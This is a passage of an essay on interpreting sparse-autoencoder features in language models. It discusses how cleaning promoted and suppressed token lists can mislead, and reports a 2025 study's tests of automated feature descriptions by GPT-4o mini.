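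In GPT-2, some features have two humps instead of a single bell curve, separating tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. The top ten tokens for such a feature can look unrelated because the trait they share is a missing leading space. Standard deviation and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) help to find features with two humps. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, picks out features that promote a small set of tokens, such as closing brackets.

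The layer 1 feature may be one of these. Nine of its ten promoted tokens have no leading space, while eight of its ten suppressed tokens have one. If half the vocabulary began with a space, a split at least this lopsided on both lists would happen by chance about once in 1,700 features. This figure overstates the evidence, because a reader notices the spaces only after failing to find anything else, and one who also tries capitals, length and language will eventually find some pattern. Still, the guess is specific enough to test by plotting all 128,256 token scores in two groups, with and without a leading space.

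### Cleaning the layer 1 lists

Suppose a researcher applies the usual repairs to this feature, one after another. The table gives the number of original entries left.

| Step | Promoted | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lists | 10 | 10 |
| Merge spellings that differ in spaces or capitals | 10 | 9 |
| Mask the two partial characters and "readcr" | 7 | 9 |
| Keep only whole words | 0 | 6 |

Merging affects only " pis" and " Pis". Neither is an English word, and the two may begin different words, such as "pistachio" and "Pisces", so merging them could combine unrelated tokens. Merging also discards the spaces, the only regularity in the two lists.

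The masking step assumes that a test has shown "readcr" to be under-trained. If no test has shown this, the mask may delete a legitimate fragment of web code. Masking the partial characters removes unreadable entries, but it would also remove much of the evidence for a feature that promotes Chinese text.

The whole-word filter is the most harmful. It removes the drug suffix, the WordPress function and every entry that looks Spanish, German or Vietnamese, and leaves the promoted list empty. It also keeps "shield", which may be a fragment. The six entries left on the suppressed side are "tack", "International", "paddle", "shield", "Satellite" and "Victory". Someone who sees only these might conclude that the feature suppresses sailing, because one can tack and paddle a boat and Nelson's flagship was the Victory.

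In practice, software would fill the gaps left by the filter with whole words from further down the list. About a quarter of the forty entries are whole words, so the tenth whole word would be at about rank 40. If the scores follow a bell curve, the score there is only 10% lower than at rank 10. The researcher would get ten English words with fairly high scores from a direction whose strongest matches are all fragments. Reporting each word's original rank would show that stronger matches had been removed.

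### Labels written from raw lists

Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually leave the reading to another language model. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* by giving GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens for a feature and asking for a one-sentence description. They compared these descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate a feature most, which is the standard method. A third method, TokenChange, gets its list of tokens by forcing the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short texts and recording which tokens' scores change most.

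The researchers judged each description by two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote 12 short texts, and did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

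The sample covered thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the smallest GPT-2. These are the percentages of descriptions that passed for three groups of features, with the input test first and the output test second:

| GPT-4o mini saw | Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward layers | GPT-2, residual stream | GPT-2, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
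| Token list | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange list | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three together | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

A score of 6.3% is possible because a description also fails if the feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, which is common for a rarely active feature. Token lists are poor guides to what activates these features. In their main results, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that token lists beat activating texts on the output test, but in the three groups here, the difference between the two is within the margin of error or close to it. Combining the evidence helps more reliably, at least on the input test.

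They describe no cleaning of the tokens and leave that to GPT-4o mini. In the prompt, they tell it that the list may contain unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon, and that it should disregard noise and look for a cohesive theme. This has some of the faults of a whole-word filter, because a labeller that treats programming jargon as noise may discard the evidence for a feature about code. The prompt also has no option for reporting that there is no theme, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators could leave a list unmarked. Nobody ran the same test with cleaned lists, so the scores don't show how much the fragments and variants lowered the results.

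Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't distinguish promoted from suppressed tokens when they wrote descriptions. For the layer 1 feature, mixing the two groups would hide the contrast between tokens with and without a leading space. The researchers acknowledge that the method may struggle with features that words don't naturally express.

The raw tokens also worked well for activating "dead" features, which never activate on the texts that researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 of these features in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts built from the features' token lists and descriptions. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successes, one listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough, while sentences written from the descriptions worked in only 12%. So the lists contained information that the one-sentence descriptions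 left out. However, the researchers describe no comparison with random tokens, and with up to 1,450 token sequences to try per feature, some would probably have worked by chance.

### Beside the texts

A fair objection to reading token lists entry by entry is that they are meant to be read alongside other evidence. An EleutherAI project on automatic labelling treats the promoted tokens as a way to sharpen an explanation based on activating texts. One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' features shows why this can work. It activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also examined 100 Gemma 2 features for which the description based on activating texts and the one based on promoted tokens had both passed the tests. They judged that the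 two descriptions complemented each other in this way in 23% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%.

The layer 1 page is harder to interpret because it shows no activating texts, only a label written by GPT-4o mini, "special characters and formatting artifacts in text encoding". Three of the ten promoted tokens are pieces of ordinary Chinese and Vietnamese that seem to support this label because they look garbled in the list. The label may therefore describe the display alphabet rather than the feature, as on the layer 24 page.

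The texts where the feature activates would show more about it than its label does. Neuronpedia gives the feature's activation density as 0.009%. If that figure comes from the 24,576 passages of 128 tokens listed on the page, the feature was active at about 280 positions. A researcher could check how often the next token at these positions begins with a space. If the feature marks places where a word or character is unfinished, that share should be far lower than across the same passages as a whole. A low share would also fit the label, because in text split into bytes the next token usually continues a character.

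If the count is ordinary, the spaces on the list were probably a coincidence, or the feature works through later layers. Thirty of the model's 32 layers come after it, and a plain token list leaves out their effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from token lists did worse on the output test in early layers. *Query Lens* tries to address this by including a feature's effects through later parts of the model, along with the tokens that activate it. It reports coherent lists for features whose ordinary logit lens lists are unreadable.
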